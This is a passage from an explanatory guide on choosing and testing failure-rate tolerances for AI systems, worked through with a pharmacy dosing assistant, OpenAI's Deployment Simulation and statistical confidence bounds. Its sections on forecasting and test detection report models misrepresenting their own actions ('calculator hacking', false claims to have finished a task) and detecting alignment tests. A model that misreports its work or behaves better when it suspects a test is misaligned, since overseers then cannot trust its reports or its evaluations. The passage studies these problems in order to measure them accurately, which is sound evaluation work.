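The pharmacy team could make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant gives an excessive dose in 1 answer in 1,000, and the team adds a second model that checks every answer and misses 1 excessive dose in 1,000. The team might multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1 answer in 1 million would give a customer an excessive dose. But if both models learned the same wrong maximum from the same outdated leaflet, the second will miss the first one's mistakes, and the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

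### Choosing the tolerance

The aircraft example uses a hazard budget, in which engineers start from the amount of harm they will accept and work back to a tolerance for the component. The pharmacy chain could do the same for potentially lethal doses. Suppose it decides that the assistant should cause at most one death in ten years. It estimates that one potentially lethal answer in 120 would lead to a death, because most customers would check the box, balk at the number of tablets or get treatment in time. The assistant will receive 120 million questions in ten years, so the budget allows 120 potentially lethal answers, or 1 in 1 million. The weak point is the estimate of what customers do, because testing the assistant can't supply it. If one potentially lethal answer in 12 led to a death, the same budget would require a tolerance of 1 in 10 million.

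Comparing the system with the people or product it replaces avoids most of this guesswork. If the chain's pharmacists state an excessive dose in 1 of every 2,000 telephone answers, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would let the assistant do so twice as often. However, the team still has to decide what to compare. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, ask whether a system should match the average human or the best one, and whether it has to do so on every measure. They think a program that detects skin cancer should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

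Matching the pharmacists' violation rate can also mean more harm in total. A free assistant that answers at once might receive ten times as many questions as the pharmacists did, and at the same rate it would give ten times as many excessive doses. Comparing the rates of potentially lethal doses is barely possible, because measuring a human error rate near 1 in 1 million would take millions of checked answers.

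The team could also weigh the expected harm against the benefit. Suppose one excessive dose in 1,000 puts someone in hospital. At the tolerance of 1 in 1,000 questions, the assistant would cause about one admission a month. Suppose also that 50,000 of the month's customers would otherwise have guessed the dose, and that one guess in 10,000 ends in hospital. The assistant would then prevent up to five admissions a month and cause about one. But if only one guess in 100,000 ends in hospital, it would prevent at most one admission every two months and do more harm than good.

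This method can also justify too much harm. With five admissions averted, it would justify release with up to 5,000 excessive doses a month, even if the team could prevent most of them with an afternoon's work.

Regulators sometimes set the tolerance, as they do for aircraft. A regulator's limit is harder for a company to adjust in its own favour, and it applies equally to competitors. Most machine-learning products have no such limit, so their makers have to use the other methods. For potentially lethal doses, a hazard budget seems best, because the harm is severe and human error rates are almost impossible to measure. Ordinary excessive doses are common enough in pharmacists' answers to be counted, so current performance is a more reliable guide for those. Comparing harm and benefit is most useful for checking whether the product should exist at all.

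### ISO 21448 and the EU AI Act

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by inadequate system functions or foreseeable misuse rather than by malfunctions. According to Burton, it requires engineers to define quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets for each safety goal.

An *acceptance criterion* defines what is safe enough in real use. Burton expresses it as the lowest tolerable probability that the model meets its guarantees, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. For the pharmacy assistant, this would be a probability of 0.999 that a dose is within the labelled maximum and 0.999999 that it is not potentially lethal. A *validation target* is a measurable result that serves as evidence that the product meets the acceptance criterion, such as no violations in 3,000 representative questions. In Pai's example, the budget of 2 in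 10,000 corresponds to an acceptance criterion, and the miss rate of at most 0.1 on test images to a validation target.

A product can reach a validation target and still fail the acceptance criterion, as a sign detector would if its misses coincided. Burton notes that one safety goal may need several validation targets, and that any measured failure rate for a complex system is approximate because nobody can describe its input distribution perfectly. Taken literally, Burton's formula, which compares the measured failure rate with the criterion, would pass the pharmacy assistant after ten correct answers, since the measured rate would be zero. Burton adds that lower targets need more exact estimates. One way to account for this is to compare an upper confidence bound on the failure rate with the criterion.

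The EU AI Act requires a similar approach for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 8 of the current *Article 9*, published in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, companies must test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Because the thresholds must be set in advance, a company can't adjust them to fit the result. If the pharmacy team chose its tolerance only after measuring a violation rate of 1 in 600, it might judge 1 in 500 reasonable because the product would pass.

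Paragraph 8 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as education and law enforcement. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Outside the public sector, a system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly. The pharmacy assistant might fall under the later date if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

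The Act contains no figures for these thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now in preparation to mostly cover procedure and leave such choices to companies. Paragraph 5 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgement. Schuett (2023) analyses a draft of the law in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* and infers that a company must stop development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, although the draft provision does not state this explicitly.

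Paragraph 5 also requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A company that had an easy way to repair a fault therefore could not leave it in place just because the violation rate was below the tolerance.

### Zero tolerance

Zero lethal doses is hard to dispute as an aim, but no sample can show that a product has achieved it. Even after a million correct answers, the violation rate could be as high as 3 in 1 million at 95% confidence. Burton argues that proof is limited too, and that engineers have to infer safety from limited evidence because nobody can verify the guarantees for every possible input to a realistic system.

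A team that declares zero tolerance still has to decide when to stop testing, and by stopping it accepts any violation rate its test could have missed. If it stops after 300 answers without a violation, it has in effect accepted a rate of up to 1%, which would allow 10,000 violations in a month with 1 million answers. An explicit tolerance of 1 in 1 million is far stricter than that, even though it sounds more permissive than zero.

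If the chain cannot accept any chance of a lethal answer, it can bar the language model from stating doses. The assistant could link to the label instead, but the team would then need to check how often it links to the wrong one.

### Differences in severity

A violation rate counts a dose 10% above the maximum the same as a dose ten times the maximum. Schuett defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a single rate measures only the probability. Setting a separate tolerance for each severity class corrects much of this problem. The National Academies likewise recommend much lower error rates for situations where errors do more harm, and note that developers can train a model with heavier penalties for more harmful mistakes.

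Two classes still group together harms of different severity. A dose that permanently damages the liver but rarely kills would have the same tolerance, 1 in 1,000, as a dose that is half a tablet too high. A third class would help, but each additional class needs its own definition, tolerance and test.

Alternatively, the team could add up the violations, weighted by severity. Suppose a potentially lethal dose counts as 1,000 points and any other excessive dose as one point. An assistant exactly at both tolerances would give 11,988 ordinary excessive doses and 12 potentially lethal ones a year, for a total of 23,988 points. Another version might give 1,980 ordinary excessive doses and 20 potentially lethal ones, for 21,980 points. The second version has the better score but exceeds the tolerance for potentially lethal doses. Weighted scores are therefore more useful for choosing between versions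 that meet every tolerance than for replacing the tolerances. The scores also depend on the weights, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a potentially lethal dose should count as much as 1,000 other excessive doses or 100,000.

Some researchers avoid fixed classes and measure the severity of the worst outputs directly. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, discusses two such measures for toxic text. The simpler one is the average severity of the worst tenth of outputs. For the pharmacy assistant, the worst tenth would be 100,000 answers a month. At least 99,000 of those would be harmless if the assistant met its tolerance. One lethal dose would barely change the average unless the team gave it an enormous weight.

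The other measure, the *tail index*, describes how slowly outputs become rarer as they become more severe. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that adding noise to a small model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The estimates used only the worst 5% of outputs, which in the pilot meant 100 outputs. The study covers four models and one set of prompts, but any estimate of a tail's shape relies on the few cases in it. Counting how often answers cross a fixed line, such as the toxicologist's limit, requires fewer assumptions.

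### People who did not choose the risk

The pharmacy chain sets the tolerance and saves money on telephone staff, but its customers and their children bear the risk because they take the medicine. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that choices about how to measure performance also determine how risks are distributed, even when developers treat those choices as purely technical.

The usual reply, that customers can read a warning and decide for themselves, works for some adults, but a toddler has no say in whether a parent uses the assistant. Adults may not have a real choice either. If the chain closes its telephone line when it launches the assistant, customers who would have preferred a pharmacist can no longer ask one.

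A better reply is to involve other people in setting the tolerance. The chain could consult patients, pharmacists and poison specialists, publish the figure and the reasons for it, and let an outside body approve it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend documenting such choices and opening them to disagreement. The European Commission's text requires companies to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but it does not require these people's consent.

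The chain cannot work out from any of this which number is fair. But that objection applies to releasing any product that can cause harm, whether or not its makers have written down a tolerance. A published figure at least gives customers and regulators something specific to challenge.

### Groups hidden by the average

An assistant can meet the overall tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and still be dangerous for some of its users. Suppose 2% of questions concern babies, and the assistant gives an excessive dose in 5% of those answers and never in any others. The overall violation rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which is exactly the tolerance. All 1,000 excessive doses a month would be in answers about babies, where the violation rate is 50 times the tolerance.

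The National Academies explain that learning algorithms usually minimise the average error, so they tend to gain accuracy on common cases by giving up accuracy on rare ones.

The obvious remedy is a *subgroup tolerance*, a limit that each named group must meet separately. If every group meets 1 in 1,000 and the groups cover all users, the overall rate must meet it too. Subgroup tolerances require more testing, because showing with 95% confidence that a group meets the limit takes about 3,000 answers for that group without a violation. A random sample would need about 150,000 questions to include 3,000 about babies, so the team would do better to sample those questions separately. Subgroup tests for potentially lethal doses are infeasible, because they would need 3 million questions about babies, which would take more than 12 years to arrive.

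If the assistant fails for one group, such as babies, the team could send all questions about that group to a pharmacist and still release the assistant for everyone else. Burton expects many applications to need such restrictions before anyone can make a convincing safety argument for them.

Subgroup tolerances protect only the groups that someone has identified. *Hidden stratification* occurs when a model performs much worse on a group that has no label in the data. The assistant might meet its tolerance for babies as a whole but fail for premature ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that skin images from different devices could form such groups. They also warn that a test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but too few Black women to reveal a failure that affects them. Adding a limit for every combination of groups soon becomes impractical,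 because the number of combinations multiplies while the test set stays the same size.

Violations can help reveal hidden groups. If pharmacists read 50 excessive doses and find that 30 concern people with kidney disease, the team can name that group, set a tolerance for it and test it with new questions. Reusing the original 50 would exaggerate the group's failure rate, because those failures are what suggested the group.

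The team may also need sensitive information, such as customers' health conditions, to know who belongs to a group. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. Companies must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

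## Drawing test inputs that represent real use

The pharmacy team's criterion for lethal doses applies to "a representative sample of what customers ask", so the team has to estimate the assistant's input distribution, which software engineers call its *operational profile*. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) defines it as the complete set of a system's operations, each with its probability. An operation is a major task, such as forwarding a phone call. Musa (1999) gives a profile for a call-forwarding service whose first three entries are answered voice calls to customers without a pager (18%), unanswered calls to the same customers (17%) and faxes (15%).

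### Building a profile

Musa and Williams describe five steps for building an operational profile. Engineers identify everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators and other computer systems. They then list the operations, ask experts to check the list, find out how often each operation occurs, and divide each figure by the total. A typical profile has between 20 and several hundred operations, and building it takes about half an hour of staff time per operation.

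The best sources of frequencies are logs from an earlier release or a similar system. Without those, engineers can use business records, ask the marketing department or, as a last resort, collect expert estimates. They can collect estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts give figures separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. Musa and Williams also suggest grouping improbable operations and giving each the same probability. That shortcut is risky for the pharmacy assistant, because most of its violations may come from questions in that group.

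A list of operations also leaves out more of what matters for a language model than for ordinary software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces and so returns the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25", whereas a language model's answer can change with the wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If a profile shows that 2% of questions concern babies, the team still needs to know how parents phrase those questions, including how they misspell words or leave out the baby's age. Images do not fit into a list of operations, so *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) estimates the profile of an image classifier as a probability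 density fitted to operational data.

The choice of profile can matter more than the choice of model. In an assessment Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The model would average 87% if nine in ten of a product's questions resembled the first set, but 59% if nine in ten resembled the second.

A profile taken from a log is an estimate. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give each kind of input a range of shares instead of a single figure. If *m* of *M* logged inputs are of one kind, the range runs from *m*/(*M* + *s*) to (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight of the assessor's prior beliefs. With *s* = 2, ten questions about babies in a pilot of 500 give a range of 2.0% to 2.4%. This range covers only the uncertainty about prior beliefs. Random variation in which 500 questions arrived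 makes the 95% range much wider, roughly 1% to 4%. Suppose the team weighted its results by this profile and every violation concerned a baby. Even if the team knew exactly how often the assistant failed on those questions, the overall violation rate would be uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

### Four sources of test inputs

A team with logs of real questions can avoid most of these difficulties by sampling them at random, because the sample reflects how often users ask each question and how they word it. Other inputs are often easier to get, but they support weaker claims about the violation rate.

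| Source of inputs | What the test results can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | The violation rate for the traffic sampled | Rare violations require very large samples |
| Hand-written cases | That a particular violation can happen | The writers may not think of the inputs that fail |
| Adversarial cases, chosen because they are likely to cause failures | How the product copes with difficult inputs | Their failure rate has no fixed relation to the rate in real use |
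| Synthetic inputs, usually written by another model | The rate for each kind of input, which the team can weight by a profile | The wording may differ from that of real users |

Zhao compares adversarial testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and random testing to the driving exam. The number of faults found in the lessons is a poor predictor of how often the driver will crash. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent only one failure every 50 years.

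*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's data on adversarial prompts with its data on real traffic. The adversarial set, "Challenging Prompts", consists of real prompts that had led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real ChatGPT traffic, the rates were 13.7 per 100,000 answers for violence and 110.2 for sexual content. The challenging prompts overstated the rate for violence by a factor of about 1,200 and the rate for sexual content by about 60, so violence wrongly appeared to be the more common problem. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

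Synthetic inputs can also make the failure rate look too low. Suppose the pharmacy team has a model write questions from parents, and the model always includes the child's age, which half of real parents leave out. If the assistant gives an excessive dose in 1 in 10,000 answers when it knows the age and 1 in 500 when it does not, the synthetic test will show a rate of 1 in 10,000, while the real rate would be about ten times as high.

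### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Random traffic from an existing product shows how the current model behaves, but a team deciding on a release needs to know about the next one. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation that replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is called the *prefix*.
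2. The new model writes the next answer, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind and measure how often it occurs. These rates are their forecasts.
5. After the release, they apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

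Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. Another model graded the answers, so both the forecast and observed rates include its errors.

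Deployment Simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the categories that allowed a comparison with Challenging Prompts included 13 cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. It still seems fair to count them, since the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold with GPT-5.1 and Challenging Prompts did not predict the rise. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than guessing. The simulation was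 right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

The forecast rates were typically close to the real ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

However, the researchers would have done about as well overall by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A team cannot use this pattern to choose a method for each category, because it does not know before the release which rates will change that much.

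The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. If a team had set a limit of 5 per 100,000 and trusted the simulation, it would have released a model with seven times that limit. The simulation was much more accurate for false statements about tool use, predicting 198.2 per 100,000 when the real rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8.

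For a release decision, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The real rate was more than double the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories. A fourfold safety margin would have covered every category except calculator hacking.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the results. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed the final set on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts were also no better than assuming the previous rates would continue.

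### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real traffic. The model and conversations in this run matched real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the setting. They compared this run with the one on GPT-5.2's prefixes to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

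The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software used to generate answers differed from the software in the real product. They have since corrected this, but the published forecasts predate the correction.

The prefixes also have a weakness, because they contain the old model's earlier answers. If the old pharmacy assistant rarely asked for a child's age and the new one always does, the old conversations will not contain the replies that parents would have given. The researchers tried simulating several turns of a conversation, but preliminary experiments showed no meaningful improvement.

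The method also works only for misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The pharmacy team could use it to check a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 for excessive doses, but checking a tolerance of 1 in 1 million for lethal doses would require other methods, such as sampling risky questions more often and weighting the results to correct for it.

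The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded only once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their audit would have detected it before the release. They acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

### Models that detect a test

Even a well-chosen set of inputs will give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py, seemed to explain most of its judgements.

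The researchers also measured how often the model explicitly stated in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This occurred in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 1.2% of one group of conventional alignment tests and 26.8% of another. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, conventional tests will understate its violation rate by an unknown amount. Replaying real conversations appears to remove most of this problem. But the forecast for calculator hacking was still far too low, so a simulation can give the wrong rate even when the model doesn't detect it.

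### Agents that use outside systems

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending requests to other computers. Its behaviour depends on what those tools return, which may differ even when the conversation is the same. If the pharmacy assistant could check stock and reserve medicines, replaying last month's questions would show it this month's stock levels and might make real reservations. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

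Their solution is to have another model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. When the simulating model had none of this extra information, the third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When it had all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

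These sessions came from a subset for which the researchers had the full state of the code, so the result may be worse where records are incomplete. A simulated tool result can also look realistic but be wrong. If the simulated label database gave the pharmacy assistant an incorrect maximum, the team would count a violation that would not have happened with the real database, or miss one that would have. A better check than realism is to replay the same model and compare its rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reports that the rates matched "just about, within error bars".

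OpenAI has continued to use such simulations. Its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Comparing two models this way is easier than forecasting a rate, because a flaw in the simulated tools may affect both models equally. A rate measured with simulated tools applies to real use only as far as the real tools behave the same way.

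### Products without logs

Outside researchers and makers of new products have no logs to replay, but they can sometimes use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

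WildChat can indicate roughly how common a problem is, but it may be unusually suitable for this test because both its conversations and the real traffic came from ChatGPT users. A general collection would also contain few questions about doses of children's syrups. For the pharmacy team, records of phone calls to the chain's pharmacists would probably be closer to real use, although people may type questions late at night that they would never ask a pharmacist aloud.

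A pilot gives the team questions from people using the actual product. Pharmacists could check every answer before the customer sees it, which would prevent most of the harm. But if a particular kind of question makes up 1 in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including one. Volunteers may also be younger or more careful than later customers.

When the team is unsure of the profile, it can calculate the violation rate for every profile it considers plausible, an approach that Zhao also recommends. Suppose the assistant gives an excessive dose in 1 in 1,000 answers about children and almost never in answers about adults. If experts expect 5% to 20% of questions to be about children, the overall rate is between 5 and 20 in 100,000. The team should compare the higher figure with its tolerance. If the range includes the tolerance, a pilot to measure the share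 of questions about children would help more than further tests of the assistant.

### Changes in use

A profile becomes outdated as customers and products change. The violation rate is a sum with one term for each kind of question. If no kind's share of traffic more than doubles, no term more than doubles, so neither does the total. This limit holds only if the assistant's chance of a violation within each kind stays the same. It also doesn't cover new kinds of question, whose previous share was zero. If questions about a newly approved medicine make up 1% of traffic and the assistant always gets the dose wrong, they add 1 in 100 to the violation rate, whatever the earlier test showed.

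*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes updating the profile by adding new counts to the old ones, and notes that the profile then changes slowly. Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's 12 million logged questions concern children, and the share among new questions then jumps to 20%. After another month and a million more questions, the combined log would show only 10.8%.

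Using only recent questions avoids this delay. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from long periods but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI's product changes during those weeks may explain part of this. But a short period contains fewer rare questions and may miss seasonal ones, such as those about flu medicine.

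The pharmacy team does not always have to repeat the whole test when use changes. Wohlin outlines a way to certify software again under new usage by recording extra measurements during the original test. The team could save its results by kind of question and recalculate the rate with the new shares, as long as the saved test included enough questions of each kind. Regular monitoring after release would show when to recalculate. If the assistant itself changes, such as through a new model or new instructions, the team needs new answers as well as new shares.

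### Traffic missing from the sample

Logs rarely include every user. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees and software that connects to the models directly. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. Their rates describe the remaining traffic, except for those from the separate coding experiment.

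Privacy choices can be related to risk. Customers who ask about strong opioids may be more likely than others to keep their conversations private. Suppose 20% of the pharmacy's customers opt out, each asking as many questions as anyone else, and the measured violation rate among the rest is 0.8 in 1,000. If the rate among those who opt out is three times as high, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.12 in 1,000

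which exceeds the tolerance of 1 in 1,000 even though the measured rate meets it. The logs cannot reveal the figure of 2.4. Without any assumption about the missing customers, the team can conclude only that the overall rate is below about 20%.

The team could pay volunteers to ask about sensitive medicines, or test the assistant on those medicines with questions from pharmacists, and use the results to judge how different the missing conversations might be. It should not read private conversations to find out. Without such tests, the team should claim only that the assistant meets the tolerance for customers who share their data.

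### Dependence between cases

A representative sample can still contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose the pharmacy team draws 500 conversations at random, each with 20 questions, and checks all 10,000 answers. If the assistant misreads a child's age at the start of a conversation, many later answers may be wrong.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the results within one conversation are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different conversations, and 1 if every answer in a conversation has the same result. When violations are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one answer violates the condition if another answer in the same conversation does.

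For *m* results with variance σ² each, the variance of their sum is *m*σ² plus ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, or *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Independent results would give *m*σ². The dependence therefore multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 questions per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 10,000 answers therefore carry as much information as about 2,080 independent ones (10,000/4.8). That number falls to about 950 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 500, the number of conversations, at a correlation of 1.

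This can reverse a release decision. If the team finds no violations in 10,000 independent answers, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 in 1,000. If those answers provide only as much information as 2,080 independent ones, the limit is about 1.4 in 1,000, which exceeds the tolerance. The correction is approximate for such rare events, and the team cannot estimate ρ from a test without violations, so it would have to use a value from an earlier test or assume a cautious one.

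Tunctürk and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They asked three models to extract hazard warnings from official pages about nine chemicals, and submitted each chemical ten times to each model. Excluding three calls that failed for technical reasons left 267 results, but the researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures concerned the same chemical. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of calls, the upper end of their estimate for the best model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

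A shared cause of failure does not make cases dependent if the team draws each question separately at random. An assistant with the wrong maximum for one syrup will fail on every question about it, but those questions appear in a random sample about as often as they do in real use. Cases become dependent when one draw brings in several related cases, such as a whole conversation or ten copies of the same question. They can also become dependent when all the tests share a temporary condition. If the label database is unusually up to date on the day of the test, every result benefits, so Zhao recommends recording such conditions with the results.

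With a correlation of 0.2, checking one answer from each of 2,080 conversations would give the team as much information as checking all 20 answers from each of 500, with about a fifth as many answers to check. The team should draw the answers at random from the whole log. If it instead picks conversations at random and then one answer from each, it will under-represent answers from long conversations unless it weights each result by the number of answers in the conversation.

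## Comparing the observed violation rate with the tolerance

Pharmacists check the assistant's answers to a representative sample of *n* questions and find *x* violations. The team must then decide whether this result shows that the true violation rate is within the tolerance. The calculations here assume that the pharmacists recognised every violation and that the questions are independent or, if they are not, that *n* is the smaller effective number of questions.

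A test can produce a *false pass*, in which a product passes although its violation rate exceeds the tolerance, or a *false failure*, in which a product fails although it meets the tolerance. The required confidence level limits only the chance of a false pass. At 95% confidence, a product with a violation rate exactly at the tolerance passes at most 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate passes less often.

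### The zero-failure test

The simplest test passes the assistant only if none of the *n* answers violates the critical condition. An assistant whose violation rate equals the tolerance *t* gives *n* clean answers with probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The team needs this to be at most α, the accepted chance of a false pass, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

(1 − *t*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *t*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

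*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *t*)

| Tolerance | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter requires ten times as many cases, but raising the confidence level adds fairly few. The team can test its 0.1% tolerance for excessive doses in a few weeks, whereas testing its criterion for lethal doses would require checking all traffic for more than four months.

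Readers can work out the 95% column without a calculator. For small tolerances, ln(1 − *t*) is very close to −*t*, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*t*. Conversely, *n* clean cases give an upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in a 1983 medical article. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) notes that the rule works well even for small samples. With 20 cases it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

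Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a patient losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. A single small series therefore could not show that keyhole surgery was safe, although the surgeons who had called it the method of choice might have been right.

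### The bound when violations occur

The zero-failure formula is a special case of the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which works for any number of violations. The 95% upper bound is the violation rate *u* at which a test would produce *x* or fewer violations only 5% of the time. It solves

C(*n*, 0)(1 − *u*)ⁿ + C(*n*, 1)*u*(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *x*)*u*ˣ(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ˣ = 0.05

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. With no violations, only the first term remains, and *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For other values of *x*, spreadsheets can find *u* as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*.

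Many programs report a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) gives the upper end of this interval as 3.62% for no events in 100 cases. The one-sided 95% bound is 2.95%. A team that only wants to know whether the rate is too high needs the one-sided bound.

When violations are rare, *u* is roughly a constant divided by *n*, and the constant depends on how many violations were observed. It is 3.00 for none, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two, 7.75 for three and 9.15 for four. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore requires about 4,740 cases if the team allows one violation and about 6,300 if it allows two.

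Each violation makes the bound jump. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) reports such jumps when Clopper–Pearson intervals are used to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In the pharmacy test, the bound would fall to 0.1% after about 3,000 answers without a violation, but it would jump to 0.16% if the next answer were an excessive dose.

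### Why the observed rate is not enough

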